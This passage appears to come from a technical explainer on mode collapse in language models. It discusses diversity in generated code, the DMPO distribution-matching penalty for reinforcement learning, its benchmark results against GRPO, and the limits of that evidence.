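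The programming experiment compared the models' solutions with people's submissions for the same problems, based on how similar the programs were in structure rather than whether they matched exactly. Before training, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. After training, all four were closer to the human level. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, at least when variety means differences in code. But this kind of training teaches models to match whatever target the developer supplies, so it doesn't show whether people's answers are the right target.

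### Distribution matching during reinforcement learning

Developers can also add a target distribution to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute mode collapse to reverse KL, which only lightly penalises a model for omitting responses that the target includes. They note that maximising reward plus an entropy bonus is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to a target that gives high-reward responses more probability. Without the entropy bonus, as in standard training, the target shrinks to the responses with the highest reward.

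This explanation seems incomplete. If a model can represent the target exactly, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the model matches it. And if Elsa and Anna earn the same reward, the objective favors neither. To explain why one name comes to dominate, the account must also include that common answers tend to gain probability faster during training, as in the example at the start of this section.

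Their method, DMPO, works on groups of sampled responses. Each response i with reward rᵢ gets a target share pᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where α controls how evenly the shares are spread. With α = 1 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The method also calculates the model's own relative preference qᵢ for each response, adjusted for length. It then adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

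L = (1/G) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

G is the number of responses in the group. Li and colleagues use squared differences instead of forward KL because KL's gradient can become very large when the model gives a response almost no probability.

This would have two weaknesses on questions with several answers. The target covers only sampled responses, so it can't restore an answer that never appears among them. It also counts responses rather than semantic classes. If nine of ten responses say Elsa in different words and one says Anna, giving each response an equal share still leaves Elsa with 90% of the group.

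Li and colleagues trained models on puzzles that have many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through many cities. They didn't test ambiguous questions. On a version of the puzzles with pictures, solutions from models trained with DMPO averaged 43.1% of the quality of those from a strong conventional solver, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

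The mathematics result is better evidence of general ability, because DMPO's extra penalty doesn't target accuracy in mathematics. But neither result measures how many different solutions a model gives. Li and colleagues also report lower entropy during training with DMPO than with GRPO, and interpret this as confident reasoning rather than collapse. They could be right, but only counting the distinct solutions to each problem would confirm it.
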